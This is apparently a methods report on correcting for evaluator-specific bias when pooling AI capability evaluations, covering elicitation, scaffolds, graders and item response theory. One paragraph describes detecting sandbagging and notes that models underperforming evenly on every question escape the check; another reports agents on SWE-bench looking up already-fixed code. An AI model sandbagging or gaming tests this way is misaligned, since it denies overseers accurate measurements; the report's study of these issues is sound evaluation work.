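# Correcting for evaluator-specific bias when combining AI safety evaluations

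## What evaluator-specific bias is and why it matters

When several organisations test the same AI model for the same ability, they often report different scores. Part of the difference is due to chance, but part recurs from model to model because each organisation prompts models, equips them with tools and marks their answers in its own way. The recurring part is evaluator-specific bias, or the evaluator effect. Polling analysts call the equivalent bias in a polling firm's results a house effect.

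The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed), has noticed evaluator-specific bias in its own results. In April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs for a model to fix. In a footnote, CAISI added that its scores on this test "tend to be lower than those of other evaluators". CAISI thought the likely causes were differences in the instructions to the model, the software around it and its budget of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The same footnote appears two months later in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Because the footnote doesn't give the size of the difference, anyone who compares that 74% with another organisation's score for a rival model cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the models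 and how much from the test set-ups.

Dangerous-capability evaluations have higher stakes than tests of bug fixing. They test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping a novice towards a biological weapon. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, nobody tests for biological risk by mounting an attack, so the results are proxies for the risk even before accounting for differences between evaluators.

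### Who does the testing, and what rests on it

Developers can see and change more of a model than other evaluators can. They hold its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, so they can test unreleased versions, train the model further for a particular task, or switch off the protections that make it refuse dangerous requests. They also decide which results to publish, and a result that a developer publishes about its own model is called self-reported. Developers test each other's models too. For example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined a Chinese competitor's model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

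Independent testers, such as the non-profit METR and the research group Epoch AI, have no frontier model of their own to sell, but they can mostly test only the public version of a model or one that a developer agrees to lend. The safety non-profit SaferAI ran into this limit with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Counting every refusal as a failure would have made the model look incapable of tasks it had only refused to do.

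Government institutes can sometimes negotiate more access to models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which the institute says does not match public deployment. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI, the American counterpart, obtained versions of three American models without the outer layer of safeguards, though the refusals trained into the models remained. Government institutes can also draw on national-security expertise when they design tests, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes. These advantages do not make them neutral by default. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reports that its officials were asked to answer informally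 to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings.

Important decisions depend on the numbers these organisations produce. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes developers' frameworks as a series of gates, in which a model must pass tests of hacking, biological knowledge and self-replication before development continues. Release decisions can depend on the same evidence. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders first because a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself seemed too risky for general release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a White House framework for testing advanced American models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an agreement under which CAISI's evaluations support federal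 procurement.

Results also determine how thoroughly evaluators test a model. AISI has described a tiered approach that starts with automated tests, done within days, and moves to weeks of expert work only if there is a concerning or surprising finding. If the automated tests systematically score too low, the expert work may never happen.

Bias does the most damage when a decision compares one result with a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra protections once a model can solve half of a set of attack tasks. A model that would solve 55% under the conditions the developer had in mind scores 47% with an evaluator whose results are eight points too low, so the developer doesn't add the protections.

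Evaluator-specific bias affects rankings less than absolute scores. When one evaluator tests two models in the same way, an effect that is equal for both cancels out of the comparison. CAISI and AISI both judged GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, though AISI based its judgment on the narrower tasks in its collection. This agreement is some evidence that the two models are similarly capable, but it would hold even if both institutes' absolute scores were far too low.

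### How a test set-up moves a score

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's list of methods includes rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, and breaking through safeguards. Even small choices can affect scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a custom prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI concedes that it is still far from being able to claim that it elicits the most a determined user might get out of a model. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret than high ones, because a test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, as Grey and Segerie note.

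A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it as an agent, so that it works through a task in many steps instead of answering once. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, gives models only one tool, the command line. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a fairly simple prompt that includes the model's token budget and a warning not to modify the tests. Vals AI says that this benchmark measures the model and the scaffold together, and that developers therefore report results under different methods.

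An autograder is a language model that scores another model's output. Some tasks don't need one. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard form of hacking test, the model has to find a hidden "flag" in a target system, and an ordinary program can check whether it did. Free-form answers to questions about laboratory work are harder to mark, so AISI gives the autograder a rubric written by experts in the field and calibrates the autograder's marks against human ones. Two evaluators with different rubrics or grading models may well mark the same answer differently.

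### The four parts of a reported result

It helps to write any reported result as a sum:

reported result = capability + evaluator effect + shared error + chance

Capability here means the target quantity, a precise statement of what a combined estimate should measure, such as the share of a defined set of attack tasks that the model solves with given tools and a given budget. Until someone states it, there is no fact about whether a score is too low. The evaluator effect is how far one evaluator's results are systematically above or below a stated reference. Shared error pushes many evaluators' results in the same direction, so comparing them does not reveal it. One source is faulty tasks in a benchmark that everybody uses. Another is an automatic check that accepts code the software's maintainers would often reject, as METR (2026) found. Chance is whatever would change if the same evaluator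 reran the same test with fresh questions or fresh attempts.

These parts behave differently. Suppose a model's true success rate on the agreed target is 60%. Evaluator A uses a clumsy scaffold that lowers the model's score by 8 points. All evaluators use the same stock of questions, whose lax answer checks raise every score by 5 points. A's results therefore centre on 60 − 8 + 5 = 57%. They vary around that centre by chance, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n) (the standard error), where p is 0.57 and n is the number of questions.

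| Number of questions | Standard error, in points | Where A's score falls in 95% of repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 47–67% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 52–62% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 55–59% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 56–58% |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the scatter in A's scores but leaves their centre at 57%. A's usual range still includes the true 60% with 400 questions, but not with 2,500, because the scores then cluster more tightly around the wrong value. The error bars that evaluators usually report with their scores describe only this scatter.

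A second evaluator, B, uses a generous scaffold that adds 4 points, so B's results centre on 69%. The expected gap between A and B is 12 points however many questions they ask. It equals the difference between their evaluator effects, because capability and shared error are the same for both and cancel out. Testing a model with several evaluators is useful because it lets us estimate this difference, but the gap doesn't show whether A is low or B is high, or reveal the 5 points of error they share. Averaging the two results gives 63%, because the evaluator effects partly offset each other while the shared error remains in full.

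(Adding percentage points is a simplification. It breaks down near 0% and 100%, where scores have no room to move, and statisticians usually work with log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

### Large effects without misconduct

Systematic differences between evaluators usually have ordinary explanations and don't imply cheating. CAISI's low coding scores, for example, probably come from its prompt, scaffold and budget, all of which are defensible choices.

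Honest mistakes can also push results up. In AISI's test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. Chance can explain very little of that result, but another hundred runs on the same setup would not have removed the head start. CAISI at one time allowed agents on SWE-bench Verified to use the internet so that they could install software the tasks required. It then found agents looking up newer versions of the code, in which human programmers had already fixed the bugs. That would raise scores, even though CAISI's scores on this test tend to run low. An evaluator effect is the net result of many such influences, some raising scores and others lowering them.

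Developers have an interest in how their models look, and DeepSeek's figures were more favorable to its model than CAISI's were. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's evaluation put it level with one about eight months old. But CAISI also reran one of the tests DeepSeek had reported, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. The disagreement seems to come mostly from which tests each side counted, rather than from false scores. Correcting for an effect requires estimating its size and direction, which can be done without judging anyone's motives.

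### Methods to borrow

Analysts who pool opinion polls treat each poll as a measurement of the same underlying support, shifted by the polling firm's consistent bias (its "house effect") and by sampling error. Because several firms poll the same race in the same weeks, analysts can estimate how far each firm's results differ from the others' and subtract the difference. They can use the average firm as the baseline, or wait for the election result, which shows how far off the polls were as a whole. The method for estimating differences between firms applies directly to AI evaluators, but AI testing has no equivalent of the election result to show how far off the evaluators are as a group.

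Meta-analysis combines separate studies of one question, typically medical trials. Its simplest form weights each study by its precision, so the biggest study dominates. The random-effects form first estimates how much the studies differ beyond chance, which for AI tests is the between-evaluator variance, and adds it to each study's own uncertainty. In the invented example, precision alone would give a test with 10,000 questions a hundred times the weight of a test with 100. If evaluator effects typically vary by 6 points, the random-effects ratio is only about 1.7. The same reasoning justifies partial pooling, which pulls a noisy estimate for one evaluator towards the group average, more strongly when that evaluator has little data.

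Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. CAISI compares models using a simple version, in which the log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. It fitted this version to 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The method could help estimate evaluator effects because two organisations rarely set the same tasks, and low scores caused by hard tasks should not be attributed to evaluator bias. When human examiners mark the answers, test theorists add a term for each examiner's severity, and the same term could represent each organisation that evaluates AI models. CAISI's version has no such term. The centre held token budgets and scaffolds constant instead, which works only for an organisation that runs all the tests itself.

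In a document on the statistics of AI testing, NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model of their results, but no published study appears to have fitted a model with evaluator effects to dangerous-capability results.

The sum of four parts determines the order of steps in correcting for evaluator bias. The analyst first defines what the result ought to measure, since an evaluator effect has no meaning without that target. The analyst then measures the differences between evaluators, using anchor models, which several evaluators have all tested, and experiments that change one piece of the set-up at a time. These methods yield only differences, so the analyst must then choose a reference, such as one trusted evaluator, the group average, or the strongest elicitation anyone has achieved. Combining the corrected results makes sense only after these steps. The combined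 estimate still needs checking against the best single evaluator, because the earlier steps don't remove errors that the evaluators share.

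## Choosing what to estimate and putting results on one scale

Someone who asks how good a model is at hacking could mean one of three things. The first is its performance under a standard set-up, with the same scaffold and budget as every other model. The second is its maximum performance, the most that a skilled and determined user could get out of it with better tools, more attempts and no safeguards. The third is its deployed performance, which is how well it hacks for an ordinary customer with the public safeguards on.

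All three are sensible quantities to estimate, but they suit different decisions. Standard performance suits comparisons between models and over time. A government worried that a hostile state will steal a model's weights needs maximum performance, because thieves can strip out the safeguards. A company deciding whether its filters are good enough for a launch needs deployed performance, and should probably look at maximum performance too in case the filters fail.

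### Why different targets don't average

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 estimates more than one quantity. For the capability tests, CAISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters that block certain requests, to measure the most the models could do. For the safeguard tests, it ran the public configurations of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two older Claude models, with the filters on. The capability results still fall somewhat short of maximum performance because the models kept their trained-in refusals and CAISI capped the tokens.

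ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, appears in both halves of the report. The capability test, run with filters off, measures the percentage of possible milestones the model reached, which was 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The safeguard test uses ten of the tasks and counts how many messages, out of 300, a model completed before it refused or a filter cut it off. GLM-5.2 never refused, so its capability score is a fair guide to what the public could get from it, while the score for Opus 4.8 describes a version the public cannot use.

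An invented example shows what goes wrong if an analyst averages across targets. One evaluator tests a model with its filters off and finds that it solves 60% of a set of attack tasks. Another tests it with the filters on and finds that it solves 6%. The average, 33%, describes neither the unfiltered model a thief could run nor the filtered one customers use. If a third evaluator repeats the filters-off test and also gets 60%, the average rises to 42%, although the model has not changed. Treating the 54-point gap as an evaluator effect would be just as bad, because correcting for it would remove a real difference between the two configurations.

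There is also no standard discount for converting an estimate for one target into an estimate for another. Safeguards should usually lower scores on dangerous tasks, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also does some damage to the model's abilities.

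Once the set-up is settled, analysts still have to choose which kind of accuracy to estimate. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates for the wider population are also uncertain due to chance in which questions were included in the test. Generalized accuracy is usually the one that matters for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker is not limited to the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

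### A record sheet for each result

Readers can rarely tell from a published score which target it estimates. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. To combine results, an analyst needs a record of most of these details for each result. The sheet below has nine fields, filled in for GLM-5.2's result on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard capture-the-flag challenges.

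| Field | What to record | GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, who hosted it, settings | Downloaded weights in 8-bit form, on CAISI's servers, with the developer's recommended settings |
| Safeguards | Outer filters and trained-in refusals, separately | No outer filters; trained-in refusals active |
| Task set | Name, version, number of tasks, scoring rule | 285 challenges; percentage completed |
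| Scaffold | Software and tools | The standard agent in Inspect |
| Token budget | Limit, and how the evaluator counts tokens | 1 million weighted tokens |
| Attempts | Tries per task; whether the best or the average counts | Not stated |
| Grader | Program, person or autograder | Completion of the challenge, which a program can check |
| Uncertainty | Size, and what it covers | 39.3% ± 2.9 points |
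| Funder | Who paid, and any stake in the result | US government |

An analyst can sometimes infer missing details by arithmetic. One attempt at each of 285 challenges would give a standard error of √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or 2.9 points. CAISI reports the same figure, so it probably counted one attempt per challenge. The match also suggests that the ± covers only chance variation across the challenges, not variation from the choice of scaffold or budget.

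STREAM is a reporting standard that would make such investigation unnecessary. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and how the results were interpreted. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

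The criteria require a report to state which versions of the model the evaluator tested, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and whether the full set of safeguards was active. If the evaluator tested only an earlier version, full credit requires an estimate of how much its capabilities differ from those of the released model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards. A report that uses an autograder must name the underlying model and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. On uncertainty, the report must give the number of runs. If details would help someone build a weapon, the developer can show them to an outside body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

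STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks if its faults are disclosed. It also has no separate item for the funder, though it covers the developer's role in any benchmark the developer built with others. The record sheet adds the funder because a later correction for conflicts of interest requires it.

Analysts should also check the sheet against the raw results where they can. For *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) collected task-by-task files for 168 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. Only 41 runs had a reported score to compare, and two of those had broken files. One file listed every task as failed, although the run's reported score was 69.6%. Including those two runs would have made one of Bulut's variance estimates more than five times as large.

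### When to keep results apart

An analyst can combine two results into one estimate if both measure the same quantity, or if someone has measured how to convert one into the other. Otherwise, the analyst should report them side by side.

Evaluations that use the same benchmark name may not measure the same thing. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. That may well be a better test, but its scores shouldn't be pooled with multiple-choice scores. It is harder to tell whether SWE-bench Verified scores are comparable. The public leaderboard counts whole tasks resolved, out of 500. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report uses 489 tasks and describes the score as the percentage of relevant test cases passed, which would give partial credit, while CAISI's earlier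 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro describes it as the percentage of tasks solved. The reported standard errors fit whole-task scoring, so the two reports may differ only in wording, but an analyst would need to ask CAISI.

How to treat a missing field depends on the field. If nobody knows whether the safeguards were on, the result could belong to either of two targets, so the analyst should leave it out of the pool. An unknown token budget is less serious, and the analyst can keep the result and widen its uncertainty.

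### One scale for models and tasks

Suppose two evaluators estimate the same quantity using different tasks. A model solves 40% of the first evaluator's tasks and 70% of the second's. The raw percentages can't show whether the first evaluator elicits less from the model or sets harder tasks. Item response theory (IRT) can separate the model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks.

The one-parameter version follows from a single assumption about odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The assumption is that if one model's odds of success are three times another's on one task, they are three times the other's on every task. Pick any model as a reference. Let θ (ability) be the natural logarithm of the factor by which a given model's odds exceed the reference model's. Let δ (difficulty) be the logarithm of the reference model's odds of failing a given task. Multiplying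 odds means adding logarithms, so the log-odds that the model solves the task are

log-odds = θ − δ

The odds themselves are then e^(θ − δ), and since a probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds,

P(success) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)) = logistic(θ − δ)

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves the task half the time. Adding 5 to every θ and every δ leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the differences between abilities and difficulties are meaningful, and the analyst has to choose a zero point.

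If all models attempt the same tasks, this version of IRT ranks them in the same order as their percentage scores, so it adds little. It becomes useful when models have attempted different tasks. For instance, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the capture-the-flag challenges and used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set.

A richer version gives each task a second parameter, its discrimination, which is how sharply success on the task separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two models with the same percentage correct can then receive different abilities, because success on a sharply discriminating task counts for more. Adopting the two-parameter version therefore changes the quantity being estimated as well as the statistical method.

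### Reading CAISI's scale

CAISI publishes its one-parameter ability estimates on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. A gap of d points corresponds to an odds ratio of 10^(d/400), so a 200-point gap is a factor of √10, or about three.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times higher (10^1.15). The corresponding difference in percentage points depends on the task.

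| If GPT-5.5 solves a task this often | DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it this often |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 88% |

Each ability has a 95% interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the abilities has a 95% interval of about ±40 points, and the ratio of odds lies between roughly 11 and 18. This interval doesn't cover errors in CAISI's set-up or choice of tasks.

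The 14-fold figure applies to single tasks, not to benchmark totals. On SWE-bench Verified the two models scored 81% and 74%, and the odds of those totals differ by a factor of only 1.5. This is partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. On a hypothetical benchmark where GPT-5.5 would solve half the tasks 99% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its total would be about 54%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's would be about 44% according to the table above. The odds of these totals also differ by a factor of 1.5, although the odds on every single task differ 14-fold. Some of the discrepancy may instead arise because the assumption behind the scale is wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs than at other things.

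The scale also depends on how benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, from cyber to mathematics, and to each benchmark within a domain. When evaluating GLM-5.2, it also fitted a separate scale to cyber tasks alone. The model matched GPT-5.2 overall, but on cyber tasks it matched the more recent Opus 4.6. Someone deciding about cyber risk should use the cyber scale, so that a mathematics score doesn't hide how strong or weak the model is at hacking.

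### Adding the evaluator

To combine results from several organisations, the equation needs the evaluator term that CAISI's version lacks. Call it η, positive if an evaluator's set-up raises success and negative if it lowers it:

P(success) = logistic(θ − δ + η)

The evaluator effect η acts on log-odds, so a value of −0.4 lowers a 50% success rate to 40%, but lowers 95% only to 93% and 5% only to 3%.

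Under this equation, data from a single evaluator can't separate task difficulty from the evaluator's effect. Suppose evaluator A has a private task that a model of ability 1 solves 27% of the time and a model of ability 2 solves half the time. These results fit a task of difficulty 2 with no evaluator effect, but they fit a task of difficulty 1 with an evaluator effect of −1 equally well. The predictions for A's private tasks depend only on the difference δ − η, so testing a hundred more models on them would give a precise estimate of that difference but still not separate δ from η. The analyst can use private tasks to compare A's models with each other, but not to determine whether A's set-up is lowering all the scores.

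Having models in common is not enough to distinguish evaluator effects from differences in task difficulty. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts separately fitted subsets of a benchmark on one scale by shifting each subset's scale until the results of models that took all of them line up. If a different evaluator had run each subset, the shift would absorb the evaluator effect along with the difference in difficulty. To separate the two, at least two evaluators must run the same tasks, preferably on the same models. A later section explains how to estimate η from such overlaps.

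Links through shared models are also weak when there are few such models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR has revised this test, and seven models have results on both versions. Costa found that when the time horizon doubled on the old version, it rose about 2.3 times on the new one, so subtracting a constant would not convert between them. Costa also used six shared models to compare MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, MMLU-Pro looked harder by a constant amount (a slope of 0.98, where 1 means a pure shift), but in raw percentages the slope was 1.31, which gives some support for working in log-odds. But with so few models, these comparisons could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference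 would take 23 to 31 models.

Differences in task difficulty can hide differences between models when the models aren't tested on the same tasks. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), a study of imagination in language models, started with a collection in which 89% of the items each had an answer from only one model, then replaced it with one fixed set for all models. On the fixed set, differences between items accounted for 74.5% of the variation in scores and differences between models for 0.41%. Comparing models item by item found reliable differences in 54 of 1,653 pairs. An analysis of the same scores that ignored which items matched found none.

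Bulut's study comes closest to fitting the equation above, with scaffolds in place of evaluators. It covers general coding tasks and no dangerous capabilities. Bulut treated each run's ability as made up of a model part, a scaffold part and a part specific to the pairing. Across 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the fit attributed 53% of the variation in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to pairings. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For most runs, the data could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, and the split came mainly from the statistical assumptions. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the scaffolds' share fell to 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The software produced estimates in both cases, so an analyst has to check the overlap before trusting them.

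Where overlap is better, the separation seems to work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, many models have run both in a fixed reference scaffold and in others. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated model abilities from all the runs and found a correlation of 0.97 with abilities estimated from the reference scaffold alone. This slightly overstates the agreement, since the reference runs were part of both calculations. Bulut removed them from one calculation and still got 0.95.

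### Joining whole benchmarks

Task-by-task results are often unavailable, and analysts then have only one total per model and benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, showed how to join these totals. The work came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind paid for it, which is the sort of thing the funder field is for. They applied the logistic equation to whole benchmarks:

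score = logistic(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed both by assigning the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

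Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which is used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale with two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A Bayesian fit gives every other model a range of plausible values relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model is below or above the benchmark's level. Ho and colleagues had that problem with the newest and hardest benchmarks, whose difficulty they thought their method overestimated.

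Neither version has an evaluator term. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with consistent set-ups, but Ho and colleagues also used outside results, which generally came from different scaffolds for different models. Any evaluator effect in these data therefore distorts the estimates of both the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The effect on the capability index depends on the benchmark's slope. If an evaluator's set-up lowers results by 0.4 in log-odds, the model would look about 2 points less capable on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test to which Epoch AI assigns a slope of 0.21. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it would look 5 points less capable, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The risk is fairly small for a model with scores on many benchmarks from many sources, but larger for one with four scores that all come from the same evaluator.

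### How far to trust the fitted scale

All the scales so far place models on a single line. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked whether that is reasonable for safety behaviour. They gave eight benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total, to 192 language models. The benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that merely sound harmful, and tells the truth. (This is a matter of how models choose to behave, so the results may not carry over to dangerous capabilities.)

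Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones, with correlations around −0.7. If those benchmarks were averaged, the opposing scores would partly cancel out, and an evaluator could raise or lower a model's average just by changing the mix of benchmarks.

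They also rejected the one-parameter model on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, some questions separated strong from weak models about ten times as sharply as others. This problem may have little practical effect on CAISI's approach. Bulut also found that the two-parameter version fitted SWE-bench Verified better, but the ability estimates from the two versions correlated at 0.995. The simpler version therefore seems good enough for ranking models that have all taken the same tasks. It may not be good enough for predicting success on a particular task or choosing a short list of informative tasks.

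The extra parameters are also hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and fitted each half separately. The 25 AdvBench questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values, a form of partial pooling, raised this to 68%. The study used 192 models, far more than any dangerous-capability test is likely to have. In an online summary, the researchers warn that new settings and future models will need their own calibration.

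Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They instructed models to be extra cautious on some questions and then looked for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models, they caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behaviour selectively. They missed most of the models that became more cautious on every question, because these looked like ordinary models with a different ability. For the same reason, this check would miss an evaluator whose set-up lowers success evenly across tasks, and only a comparison with other results could reveal the effect. A scaffold that breaks on one type of task should be much easier to detect.

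In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well the standard statistical tools work for AI benchmarks. School exams have thousands of test-takers and perhaps fifty questions, while AI benchmarks have many questions and few models. The models also tend to cluster at similar abilities instead of following the smooth bell curve that the tools are designed for. Jiang and colleagues simulated results with known true values, based on six real benchmarks, and tried four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods that can handle that scale sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates for individual questions when the models were few or unevenly spread. Bulut reports that question parameters were estimated poorly with 30 test-takers.

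Thirty models would be a lot for a combined dangerous-capability estimate, so the analyst should probably start with the one-parameter version, which has the fewest parameters to estimate. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues also recommend that analysts simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the method recovers the values used to generate them. Bulut did this for 15 models and 6 scaffolds, about the size of a realistic pool of evaluators. The method recovered the runs' abilities almost perfectly. Its estimates of the scaffold effects correlated with the true values at 0.95 in the most favourable conditions, but at only 0.57 when scaffolds differed little and each model responded to them in its own way. Each fit took about seven seconds, so analysts should run the same check before publishing a set of evaluator effects.

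## Measuring the effect of prompts, tools, budgets and model access

The evaluator effect η is a single number that combines the effects of many choices, from the wording of the prompt to the company whose servers run the model. An evaluator can measure the effect of one choice by testing the same model twice and changing only that choice.

It helps to use the same questions both times, because any question that the model passes twice or fails twice cancels out. Let b be the share of questions that the model passes only under the new setting, and c the share it passes only under the old one. With n questions,

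effect of the change = b − c

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight collections of cybersecurity questions with 10 models. The questions mostly test knowledge and analysis, not hacking. For one collection, CyberMetric, the original paper and the released code specified different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each word. Switching between them changed the result on 274 of 500 questions for a model called Primus-Merged and moved its score by 40 points. About 237 questions must therefore have changed in one direction and 37 in the other, which gives the 40-point difference a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance can't explain it.

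If a change affects only what happens after the model answers, such as a different grading rule, evaluators can apply it to stored answers and see its exact effect. If the change comes earlier, the model has to answer again, and its randomness gets mixed into the comparison. Setting the temperature, the main control on randomness, to zero doesn't fully solve this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testers, notes that answers can still vary because of how providers batch requests. Evaluators should therefore run each setting several times.

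### Prompts and sampling settings

A prompt can affect how well a model reasons, or only whether the grading software can read its answer. A low score caused by formatting is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Epoch AI found that a few older models scored about 15%, below the 25% they would get by guessing, because they didn't put their answers in the required format. CyberMetric's answer template contained a placeholder that caused problems for four of the 10 models Berriche and colleagues tested. One copied out the placeholder instead of answering. Removing the placeholder fixed the problem for all four.

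How to correct a score for a missing prompt depends on why the prompt helps, as the mathematics results for GLM-5.2 show. CAISI's scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Suppose leaving it out lowers a score from 97% to between 87% and 92%. In log-odds, this is a shift of 1.0 to 1.6, and the same shift would lower a score of 50% to between 17% and 26%. But if the prompt only stops 5–10% of answers from being lost to bad formatting, a score of 50% would fall to about 45–47% without it. Formatting seems the more likely explanation, because the prompt mostly specifies a layout, but only reading the failed answers would settle it. CAISI also doesn't say in its note whether the other models received the same prompt, which matters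 for comparing them with GLM-5.2.

For modern models on simple tests, the wording may matter less. Epoch AI found that four popular software packages for running GPQA-Diamond each worded the prompt differently, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. It then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

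Prompts and temperatures may still have an effect. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 3 points, because the standard error on 198 questions is 3 points at a score of 77%. If a change of prompt flips 15% of the answers, an evaluator needs about 1,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. Repeating the same 198 questions many times is easier, but it only measures the effect on those questions.

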